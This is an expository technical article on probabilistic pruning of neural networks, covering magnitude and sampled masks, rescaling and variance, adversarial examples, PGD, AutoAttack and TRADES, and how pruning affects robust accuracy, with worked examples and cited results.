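# Probabilistic pruning of neural networks: magnitude, learned scores and robustness

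## What pruning removes and what robustness measures

Pruning removes connections from a neural network, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Each weight is the strength of one connection between a unit in one layer and a unit in the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples, and pruning permanently sets some of the weights to zero. Probabilistic pruning keeps each connection with some probability, while more familiar methods definitely keep or remove each one, which is equivalent to using only probabilities of 1 and 0.

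The original motive for pruning was to save energy. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) reported that fetching a 32-bit number from external memory used about 640 picojoules on chips at the time, compared with 3.7 for a multiplication. By their estimate, a network with a billion connections, running twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far too much for a phone. They pruned AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

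That result concerns accuracy on ordinary photographs. Pruning is harder when the network must also withstand tampered inputs, and most of the terms below are needed to describe that problem.

### Masks, sparsity and the order of work

A mask is an array of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying weights and mask entry by entry gives the pruned network: the weights (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2) under the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) become (0.8, 0, 0, −1.2). Sparsity is the fraction removed, here 50%. For a network with $p$ weights $w$ and a target sparsity $s$, at most $k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor$ entries of the mask $m$ may equal 1, and the ideal mask solves

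$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k} \ \sum_{i} L(w \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i).$$

Here $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product, $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the network's output on input $x_i$ fits the correct label $y_i$. Nobody can solve this exactly for a real network because there are too many masks to compare. Even keeping ten weights out of twenty allows 184,756 masks. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts, such as keeping the largest weights or attaching a learned score to each connection.

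Unstructured pruning uses a mask whose entries can take any pattern. Structured pruning removes whole blocks of weights, such as a filter, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. Removing a filter shrinks the table of weights, so the network runs faster on any computer, whereas scattered zeros give little speedup without special hardware. However, structured pruning generally loses more accuracy. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving their resistance to attack, and re-tested those with usable code. HARP, a method that learns both a score for each weight and a rate for each layer, kept 45.40% accuracy under attack at 90% sparsity when it removed single weights and 41.59% when it removed filters. On the same network and data, TwinRep, one of the four methods tested in both forms,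 did slightly better when it removed filters.

The usual procedure, which goes back to Han and colleagues, has three stages. Pretraining is the ordinary training of the full network. Pruning then removes every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold, which Han and colleagues set for each layer as a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Finally, fine-tuning trains the surviving weights further while the mask holds the others at zero. Han and colleagues found fine-tuning indispensable at high sparsity, since it let them prune to about a tenth of the connections before accuracy began to fall, compared with a third without it. The surviving weights should keep their trained values, because reinitializing them gave worse results. Pruning and fine-tuning in several rounds raised the reduction for AlexNet from fivefold to ninefold, though the retraining took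 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

In that paper, the share of weights that survived pruning ranged from 84% in AlexNet's first layer to 9% in its two largest. Han and colleagues also tried removing weights at random, with probabilities that depended on each weight's absolute value, and reported worse results than with the threshold.

Not all methods follow the three-stage order. Of the 26 methods in the survey, 15 prune after training, 6 look for a sparse network first and then train it, and 5 change the mask during training.

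### Adversarial examples and how to find them

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. Such an input is an adversarial example. The definition needs a limit, because anyone can change a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by replacing every pixel. Take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly. An altered image $z$ is adversarial within the limit $\epsilon$ if the network assigns it to a wrong class and

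$$\max_j |z_j - x_j| \le \epsilon,$$

so that no pixel value has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers also use other distances, such as the ordinary Euclidean one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255: on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each colour value may rise or fall by 8.

To find adversarial examples, an attacker who knows the weights can follow the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast attack of this kind, and its familiar form moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

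$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel that starts at 100 may go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. Another step up would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. The gradient is recomputed at each step, so the path can change direction where a single long step would overshoot.

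Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so it depends on both the network and the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a single CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

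The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero in almost every pixel. An attack that followed this gradient reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

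AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not change when a network scales up its outputs. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, and the settings are the same for every network, so evaluators have no opportunity to choose weaker ones. Among 49 published defences without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Results from PGD alone are not directly comparable with results from AutoAttack.

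### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_w \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

For each batch of images, PGD first searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner maximum is the robust loss, which PGD only approximates. This procedure is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

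Robustness also requires a larger network, which conflicts with pruning. A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout a small box around each image, so the boundary between classes must wind around boxes instead of points. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a simple digit classifier. The smallest versions failed to learn when trained against PGD, giving every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. However, these were small dense networks, and a large network pruned to the same number of weights has many more ways to arrange them. The experiment gives a reason to expect pruning to interfere with robust training, but it does not show at what sparsity this would start.

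A second training loss, TRADES, separates accuracy from stability. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from an identity. An attack succeeds either because the network was wrong on the clean image already, or because the image lay on the correct side of a class boundary but within $\epsilon$ of it. Robust error is the sum of the two. TRADES has a term for each:

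$$\min_w \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_w(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_w(x), f_w(x')) \Big].$$

The first term is the clean loss. The second compares the output on the altered image $x'$ with the output on the clean image, not with the correct label, so it penalises any change of prediction. The weight $\beta$ (written as $1/\lambda$ in the paper) controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68% and 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and 81.72%. The first increase added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about four of clean accuracy, while the second added six and lost five. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, which probably overstates it by a few points.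 A TRADES network with a published robust accuracy of 56.43% later scored 53.08% under AutoAttack.

### Four properties under one name

Resistance to attack, the property discussed so far, is only one of four that go by the name of robustness.

Certified resistance is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's answer. The share of test images that a network classifies correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. These bounds can be close, as they were for one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where Croce and Hein quoted a verified lower bound of 93.32% and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. Bounds this close could not be proved for harder cases at the time, and on CIFAR-10 with large changes, provable methods performed much worse than adversarial training.

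Accuracy on corrupted or shifted data measures how well a network does on average when no adversary chooses the changes. The images may contain fog, blur or sensor noise, or come from a different camera or hospital than the training set. Fog can change most pixels by far more than 8/255 of their range, so a network that resists every change within that limit is still not guaranteed to classify foggy images correctly.

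Robustness to weight errors is a network's ability to stay accurate when its input is intact but some of its stored weights are wrong. Such errors occur when a memory fault flips a bit or an analogue chip stores a value slightly inaccurately. To test this, researchers introduce errors into the weights at a stated rate and measure the remaining accuracy.

A certificate implies resistance to attack for the same image and the same limit. Otherwise, good results on one of the four properties do not establish another, so a claim that pruning "improves robustness" means little unless we know which property the experiment measured.

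### Equal on clean images, unequal under attack

People who prune networks normally track sparsity and clean accuracy, neither of which shows how the network will perform under attack. Piras and colleagues tested two methods, FlyingBird and PwoA, by pruning ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 99% sparsity. Clean accuracy was similar, at 75.40% for FlyingBird and 76.33% for PwoA, but under AutoAttack accuracy fell to 42.02% for FlyingBird and 28.95% for PwoA.

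The gap can open before clean accuracy gives much warning. HARP and PwoA started from the same adversarially trained network, which had 81.30% clean and 49.48% robust accuracy. Piras and colleagues measured them at three sparsities:

| Sparsity | HARP: clean | HARP: AutoAttack | PwoA: clean | PwoA: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.38 | 45.40 | 83.29 | 45.35 |
| 95% | 83.38 | 45.69 | 82.58 | 41.25 |
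| 99% | 83.11 | 45.50 | 76.33 | 28.95 |

The two are indistinguishable at 90%, but at 95% they differ by less than one point on clean images and by more than four under attack.

HARP and PwoA differ in three ways that could account for this. HARP selects the connections to keep by learned scores, while PwoA selects them by absolute value after an optimisation that shrinks the dispensable ones. HARP also sets a separate pruning rate for each layer, whereas PwoA removes the same fraction from every layer. Finally, they use different losses. HARP fine-tunes by adversarial training, and PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the original one. The table therefore shows the combined effect of these choices, but not how much each contributes.

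Piras and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of layer rates. They pruned ResNet-18 to 99% sparsity by absolute value alone and changed only how the removals were spread over the layers, using a published formula that takes little compute. Robust accuracy rose from 30.04% to 36.98%, higher than several of the more elaborate methods in their survey achieved at the same sparsity.

As for the loss, the formula for the ideal mask carries over with one alteration, the maximum from adversarial training inside the sum:

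$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k} \ \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

A connection that hardly affects the clean loss may have a large effect on the robust loss, and a pruning method that uses only clean images cannot detect that effect.

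## Writing a pruning scheme as a random transformation

The ideal mask defined above is a single fixed choice. A probabilistic scheme instead sets a keep probability for every connection and leaves the mask itself to chance. Let $w_{ij}^{(l)}$ be the weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and let $p_{ij}^{(l)}$ be its keep probability. Pruning turns the weight into

$$\tilde w_{ij}^{(l)} = m_{ij}^{(l)}\, w_{ij}^{(l)}, \qquad P\big(m_{ij}^{(l)} = 1\big) = p_{ij}^{(l)}.$$

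The layer keep rate, which is the expected density of the layer, is the average of its keep probabilities. With $D_l$ connections in layer $l$,

$$\bar p^{(l)} = \frac{1}{D_l} \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}^{(l)}.$$

In deterministic pruning, such as magnitude pruning with a threshold, every $p_{ij}^{(l)}$ is 0 or 1, so only one mask is possible. Uniform random pruning gives all connections in a layer the same probability. Dropout repeats this operation at every training step, switching units off at random. Training can also set the keep probabilities, as a later section explains.

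### Three ways to draw the mask

The keep probabilities do not determine how the draws for different connections depend on each other. The simplest choice is an independent draw for each connection. The number of connections kept then has variance $\sum p(1-p)$. In a layer of 10,000 connections with keep probability 0.1, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30. This variation hardly matters in large layers. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, drew independently for 261,632 connections per network and always came within 0.2 percentage points of the intended sparsity.

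A second option fixes the number of connections kept in advance, which is useful when the memory for the pruned network is fixed. *Efficient Unbiased Sparsification* (Barnes, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with unequal keep probabilities that add up to a whole number $k$. The method lays intervals whose lengths are the keep probabilities end to end along a line of length $k$. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, marks that point and every point a whole number further along, and keeps the connections whose intervals contain a mark. For example, the probabilities 1, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625 add up to 2. A starting point of 0.7 puts marks at 0.7 and 1.7, which fall in the first and third intervals, so the method keeps the first and third connections.

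Sampling with replacement picks one connection at a time and may pick the same one more than once. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) uses it to approximate a matrix by a sparse one. Each pick contributes one entry divided by its probability of being picked, and the average of $n$ picks has at most $n$ non-zero entries. Qian and Klabjan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning*, instead use it to pick the weights to remove. Because some picks repeat, 5,000 picks from a layer of 10,000 weights remove only about 3,935.

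Repeated draws also waste information. If we estimate the average of $K$ numbers from $M$ equally likely draws, the variance without replacement is $(K-M)/(K-1)$ times the variance with replacement, or roughly half when $M$ is half of $K$. *Protected Unbiased Sparsification* (2026) extends this classical factor to unequal probabilities.

### Rescaling the survivors

Removing connections usually shrinks a unit's input. If 100 connections each contribute 1 to the input and each survives with probability 0.5, the input falls from 100 to about 50, but the rest of the network learned its weights when the input was near 100.

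The usual remedy is to divide each surviving weight by its keep probability:

$$\tilde w_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\, w_{ij}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde w_{ij}] = p_{ij} \cdot \frac{w_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij}) \cdot 0 = w_{ij}.$$

Wangni, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization*, used this rule to sparsify the gradients that computers exchange when they train a model together, and the algebra is the same for weights. The rule has no effect in deterministic pruning, because every surviving weight is kept with probability 1.

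Rescaling increases the expected squared error of a single weight from $(1-p)w^2$, a formula that *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (2020) derives for whole vectors, to $(1-p)w^2/p$. But it also makes each weight's error zero on average, so the errors no longer tend to add up in the same direction. In the example with 100 connections, the input without rescaling has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, so its expected squared error is 2,525. With rescaling, the standard deviation doubles to 10, but the mean is correct and the expected squared error drops to 100.

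The correction makes a unit's input right on average, but not always its output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the correct input is 0 and pruning produces +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input is still 0, but the average output is 0.5. These errors can build up over several layers, so a small variance matters even when every unit's input is right on average.

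### The keep probabilities with the smallest variance

Consider one unit with input $z = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the signal arriving on connection $j$. After pruning with rescaling, the input is $\tilde z = \sum_j (m_j/p_j)\, w_j x_j$. An entry $m_j$ that equals 1 with probability $p_j$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p_j(1-p_j)$. Dividing by $p_j$ divides the variance by $p_j^2$, and independent draws have variances that add up, so

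$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z) = \sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2\, \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}.$$

The last factor is 1 at a keep probability of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01.

To choose good probabilities, we average over inputs. Let $a_j$ be $|w_j|$ times the root mean square of $x_j$, that is, $a_j = |w_j| \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]}$. The average variance is then $\sum_j a_j^2/p_j - \sum_j a_j^2$. Only the first sum depends on the probabilities. If the expected number of survivors is fixed at $\sum_j p_j = k$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

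$$\Big(\sum_j a_j\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_j \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{p_j}}\, \sqrt{p_j}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{p_j}\Big)\Big(\sum_j p_j\Big) = k \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{p_j}.$$

The two sides are equal exactly when $p_j$ is proportional to $a_j$. The smallest possible variance is therefore $(\sum_j a_j)^2/k - \sum_j a_j^2$, and we reach it by keeping each connection with probability proportional to its weight's absolute value times the root mean square of its signal. Wanda, a pruning method for language models, ranks connections by this same product. The argument also works for a whole layer if we add the variances of all its units' inputs.

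This holds as long as no probability exceeds 1. Otherwise the solution has the form $p_j = \min(\lambda a_j, 1)$, as Wangni and colleagues proved for the reverse problem of keeping as few entries as possible within a given variance. The largest entries are then always kept, and the remaining budget is divided among the others.

The gain over uniform probabilities depends on how unequal the weights are. There is no gain if the weights are all the same size and carry equally strong signals. Qian and Klabjan found that weights in the inner layers of trained networks roughly follow a normal distribution. For such weights, with equally strong signals and a keep rate of 10%, the formula gives about 40% less variance than uniform pruning.

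### Four weights and two expected survivors

Suppose a unit has weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and, for simplicity, no activation function. If all four inputs equal 1, the correct output is 3.6. Pruning should keep two of the four connections on average.

Probabilities proportional to magnitude start as 1.111, 0.556, 0.278 and 0.056. The first exceeds 1, so we cap it at 1. The other three must then add up to 1, so we multiply them by 1.125 to get 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. Wangni and colleagues suggest this procedure, and they repeat it if the scaling pushes another probability above 1.

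| Scheme | Keep probabilities | Mean output | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, rescaled | 0.5 for all | 3.6 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Squared magnitude, capped, rescaled | 1, 0.794, 0.198, 0.008 | 3.6 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Magnitude, capped, rescaled | 1, 0.625, 0.3125, 0.0625 | 3.6 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Magnitude, capped, not rescaled | 1, 0.625, 0.3125, 0.0625 | 2.79 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
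| Two largest kept | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Most of the improvement over uniform pruning comes from protecting the largest weight, which accounts for 4 of the 5.26 units of variance. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) recommends basing the probabilities on squared magnitudes when making a matrix sparse, but here that gives the smallest weight too low a chance of being kept. It almost never survives, and when it does, rescaling raises it from 0.1 to 12.6, which causes half of the remaining variance. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* averages the probabilities based on squared magnitude with those based on magnitude, which limits how much rescaling can enlarge small entries.

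Under the plain rule, every survivor below the cap has the same size after rescaling. Here 1, 0.5 and 0.1 each become 1.6 if they survive, and their original sizes affect only how often that happens.

If the number of survivors is fixed at exactly two, the variance is zero. The weight of 2 always survives, together with one of the others at 1.6, so the output is 3.6 in every draw. Barnes and colleagues prove that their scheme always preserves the total in this way. But the variance is zero only because all the inputs are equal. If the third input is −1, the correct output is 2.6, and the scheme gives 3.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 2.2. Independent draws still give a variance of 1.30, which does not depend on the signs. Fixing the number of survivors reduces the variance when the contributions have the same sign and can increase it when they partly cancel.

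### What randomness costs and what it buys

Keeping the two largest weights gave the lowest error among the schemes in the table, but random pruning can do better when many small contributions add up. For example, one weight of 2 and a hundred weights of 0.1 give an output of 12 when every input is 1. With a budget of eleven weights, keeping the largest ones gives 3, a squared error of 81. The random scheme keeps the large weight, keeps each small one with probability 0.1 and raises the small weights it keeps to 1. Its output is 12 on average, with a variance of 9.

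The random scheme loses its advantage if half of the small weights are negative. The correct output is then 2, the removed contributions nearly cancel, and the squared error is at most 1 whichever ten small weights survive. The random scheme still has a variance of 9. So the comparison depends on whether the connections that a threshold would remove change the output in the same direction.

Senthil and Chaudhuri make a similar argument about redundant connections. Suppose a group of connections do the same job, and the network needs only a few of them. Each one looks dispensable, so a threshold on importance can remove the whole group. Sampling leaves a few, and rescaling makes them strong enough to replace the rest.

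Rescaling is correct only on average over masks, but a network deployed with a fixed mask uses a single draw. The error from an unlucky draw remains unless someone fine-tunes the weights or draws a new mask. Drawing a new mask for every input averages out more of the error, but it also changes what an attacker faces, as the section on deployment discusses.

### A comparison of keep probabilities in recurrent networks

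Senthil and Chaudhuri tested sampling and rescaling on recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back into one another. They trained 24 networks of 512 units, three for each of eight tasks, such as remembering a stimulus through a delay and producing a sequence of responses. They pruned the recurrent connections once, at sparsities from 10% to 80%, without fine-tuning. They tested the networks on ordinary task inputs, without attacks.

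Their main rule comes from Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*. It injects noise into the network and measures how the units fluctuate. A connection with positive weight gets the keep probability

$$p_{ij} = K\, w_{ij}\, \mathrm{Var}(x_i - x_j),$$

capped at 1, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two units and $K$ sets the overall density. For a negative weight, the rule uses $|w_{ij}|$ and the variance of the sum $x_i + x_j$. If two units joined by a positive connection rise and fall together, they probably also influence each other by other routes, so the direct connection is more likely to be redundant. Moore and Chaudhuri proved that the rule preserves the spectrum of the weight table, and with it the network's dynamics, even as the share of removed connections approaches 1. However, the proof covers only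 certain linear and ReLU-like networks with symmetric connections. The networks in the 2026 study are neither linear nor symmetric.

Each result below is a retention score, which is the pruned network's accuracy divided by the original network's, averaged over the whole range of sparsities. A pruned network that only guesses scores about 0.1.

| Source of the probabilities | Sampled and rescaled | Highest scores kept, no rescaling |
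|---|---|---|
| Noise-based rule | 0.862 | 0.748 |
| Magnitude | 0.856 | 0.689 |
| Uniform | 0.652 | 0.09 (random removal) |
| Noise-based, shuffled among connections | 0.342 | – |

Sampling and rescaling improved both informed rules and almost eliminated the difference between them. The remaining gap of 0.006 is within statistical error. At 60% sparsity, sampled magnitude pruning retained 82% of the original accuracy, compared with about 42% for ordinary magnitude pruning.

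Shuffling the keep probabilities did more harm than making them uniform, which fits the variance formula. Shuffling assigns tiny keep probabilities to some large weights, and each of these weights adds $w_j^2 x_j^2 (1-p_j)/p_j$ to the variance.

Senthil and Chaudhuri tested whether rescaling works simply by restoring the total strength of the recurrent signal. They applied ordinary magnitude pruning and then multiplied all surviving weights by a common factor. Retention was 0.352 when the factor restored the total absolute weight and 0.081 when they divided by the density, both far worse than leaving the survivors unscaled. Under the sampling rule, the largest weights have keep probabilities near 1 and should barely grow, whereas a common factor enlarges them in the same proportion as the rest.

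Full rescaling was slightly too strong. At 70% sparsity, the median surviving weight grew by a factor of 2.3, but the largest factor in each network averaged 872. Limiting the factor to about 3.7 raised the retention of the noise-based rule from 0.862 to 0.889. Sampled magnitude reached 0.862 with its own best limit. The limit adds some error to the average but reduces variance, as the row without rescaling did in the four-weight example. Much tighter limits did serious damage. Senthil and Chaudhuri chose the limits for both rules on the same 24 networks that they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other networks.

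These results seem to contradict Han and colleagues, who found that random removal based on magnitude worked worse than a threshold. One possible reason is that they retrained the remaining weights, which can restore a lost signal without rescaling. The 2026 study leaves open whether sampling would keep its advantage after fine-tuning or in image classifiers.

### When a pruned network stays close to the original

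Qian and Klabjan asked how wide a network must be for pruning to leave its outputs nearly unchanged. Let $F$ be the original network and $f$ the pruned one, without rescaling or fine-tuning. They call the two close if the outputs differ by at most a chosen gap $\eta$ for every input of length at most 1:

$$\sup_{\|x\|_2 \le 1} \|f(x) - F(x)\|_2 \le \eta.$$

Separate theorems cover magnitude pruning and random pruning. In both, the first and last layers stay intact, every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and the output, and the activation functions have bounded slope and map 0 to 0, as ReLU does. Pruning removes $\lfloor D^{1-\alpha} \rfloor$ weights from an inner layer with $D$ weights, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so a larger $\alpha$ means less pruning.

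For magnitude pruning, they assume that the weights of a layer are independent and uniformly distributed between $-K/\sqrt{n}$ and $K/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the larger of the two widths that the layer connects. With probability at least $1-q$, the pruned network is close to the original if the narrowest hidden layer has width

$$d \ge \max\left\{ C_1^{1/\alpha},\ \Big(\frac{C_2}{\eta}\Big)^{1/\alpha},\ \Big(\frac{C_3}{q}\Big)^{1/\alpha},\ C_4 + C_5 \log\frac{1}{q} \right\}.$$

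The constants depend on the number of layers and the slopes of the activation functions.

For random pruning, the weights must still be independent with mean zero, but each may have its own distribution. The mean of each squared weight must be at most of order $1/n$, and the mean of its fourth power at most of order $1/n^2$. With high probability, there must also be a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. The conclusion is the same, except that the constants differ and the width requirement is higher, with the exponent $1/\alpha$ on $C_2/\eta$ becoming $4/\alpha$. In addition, $\alpha$ has an upper limit that depends on the layer widths. A third theorem covers random removal of filters from convolutional networks.

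With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the gap $\eta$ multiplies the width used in the proof by 4 for magnitude pruning and by 256 for random pruning, once the term that depends on $\eta$ determines that width. The proofs show that these widths are sufficient, but much narrower networks could also work.

The amount of pruning is a more serious limitation. An inner layer that connects 1,024 units to 1,024 others has about a million weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$, pruning removes 1,024 of them, or 0.1%. Removing 25% requires $\alpha = 0.1$, and halving the gap then requires a network 1,024 times as wide, even under magnitude pruning. For 90% sparsity, $\alpha$ is about 0.008, and the width must grow by a factor with forty digits. The theorems show that wide networks tolerate light pruning, but they are not useful at the sparsities in most robustness experiments.

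### What closeness implies under attack

The definition of closeness covers every input up to a given length, including altered images, so it is stronger than agreement on test images. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\eta$, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$. Suppose that, for every alteration within the attack limit, the original network scores the correct class more than $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$ above every other class. Then the pruned network also classifies all of these altered images correctly. A robustness certificate for the original network would therefore carry over to the pruned one if it guaranteed this margin.

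The same reasoning applies to failures. If the original network scores a wrong class above the correct one by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$ on an altered image, the pruned network misclassifies that image too. The pruned network may also misclassify, under attack, any image that the original classifies correctly under attack by only a narrow margin.

The gap between the two outputs also depends on the length of the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if they range from 0 to 1, its length can reach about 55. The networks in the theorems have no constant terms, so with ReLU, multiplying the input by 55 multiplies both outputs and the gap between them by 55. A gap of 0.01 for inputs of length 1 can become 0.55 for a bright image, which may exceed the margin.

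Agreement on clean test images alone does not guarantee any of this, as PwoA's results in the previous section showed. Even if the two networks' outputs are close on all inputs, the difference between their gradients can be arbitrarily large. Small, rapid variations in the pruned network's output can make PGD miss adversarial examples that still exist, so measured robust accuracy may rise.

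## Choosing connections by magnitude

Magnitude pruning ranks a trained network's weights by absolute value and removes the smallest until the network reaches the target sparsity. Fine-tuning follows, often in several rounds, as in the procedure of Han and colleagues. In *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions*, Labach and Valaee (2020) tested a schedule that raises sparsity by ten percentage points at a time up to 90%, with fine-tuning after each increase.

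Magnitude pruning can keep different weights depending on whether it ranks them within each layer or across the whole network. Suppose one layer has weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the next has 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At 50% sparsity, ranking within each layer keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Ranking across the whole network keeps all of the first layer and deletes the second, so no signal gets through. Global ranking is useful because some layers tolerate more pruning than others, but it can remove too much from an important layer whose weights are typically small. LAMP, covered in the section on layer keep rates, rescales the magnitudes within each layer before ranking them globally.

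### Why small weights go first, and what the rule ignores

A connection adds $w_j x_j$ to its unit's input, so if all signals are equally strong, removing the weight with the smallest magnitude changes the input least. This rule also needs no data and requires sorting the weights only once. Labach and Valaee chose it partly because an earlier comparison had found no practical advantage in more complex criteria.

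Signals are rarely equally strong, but magnitude pruning, unlike Wanda, ignores their strength. A weight of 0.1 on a signal of 10 contributes twice as much as a weight of 0.5 on a signal of 1, but magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight first.

The rule also ignores the loss. Let $d$ be the vector that holds the removed weights and is zero elsewhere. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, estimate the change in loss from pruning as

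$$\Delta L \approx \left| -\nabla L^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d \right|,$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so removing a single weight costs about $\tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$. Removing a weight of 0.1 with curvature $H_{ii} = 100$ raises the loss by 0.5, while removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.125. The entries of $H$ off the diagonal matter as well, because they reflect redundancy between connections.

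Finally, the rule does not account for attacks. If a linear classifier gives the right answer when $\sum_j w_j x_j$ is positive, an attacker who can change every input by up to $\epsilon$ can lower this sum by up to $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. If $s_j$ is the average signal on connection $j$, counted as positive when it pushes towards the right answer, the connection contributes $|w_j|\, s_j$ on clean inputs and $|w_j|(s_j - \epsilon)$ under attack. With $\epsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$, a weight of 2 on a signal of 0.04 contributes 0.08 on clean inputs but only 0.017 under attack. A weight of 0.5 on a signal of 0.1 contributes 0.05 on clean inputs and 0.034 under attack. Pruning by magnitude favours the larger weight, which helps clean accuracy more, even though the smaller one helps robust accuracy more.

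### Gibbs pruning

Gibbs pruning replaces the sharp cut with keep probabilities that rise smoothly with magnitude. Labach and Valaee borrow the idea from statistical physics, where a hot system moves between states at random and a cold one settles into the state of lowest energy. They define an energy that is lowest for the mask that magnitude pruning would choose. In their best-performing version, each connection is drawn independently with keep probability

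$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta (w_i^2 - Q)}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the squared weight at which the magnitude cut would fall, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls the randomness. For the weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at 50% sparsity, $Q$ lies halfway between 0.25 and 1, at 0.625:

| $\beta$ | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.628 | 0.372 | 0.297 |
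| 10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| to infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

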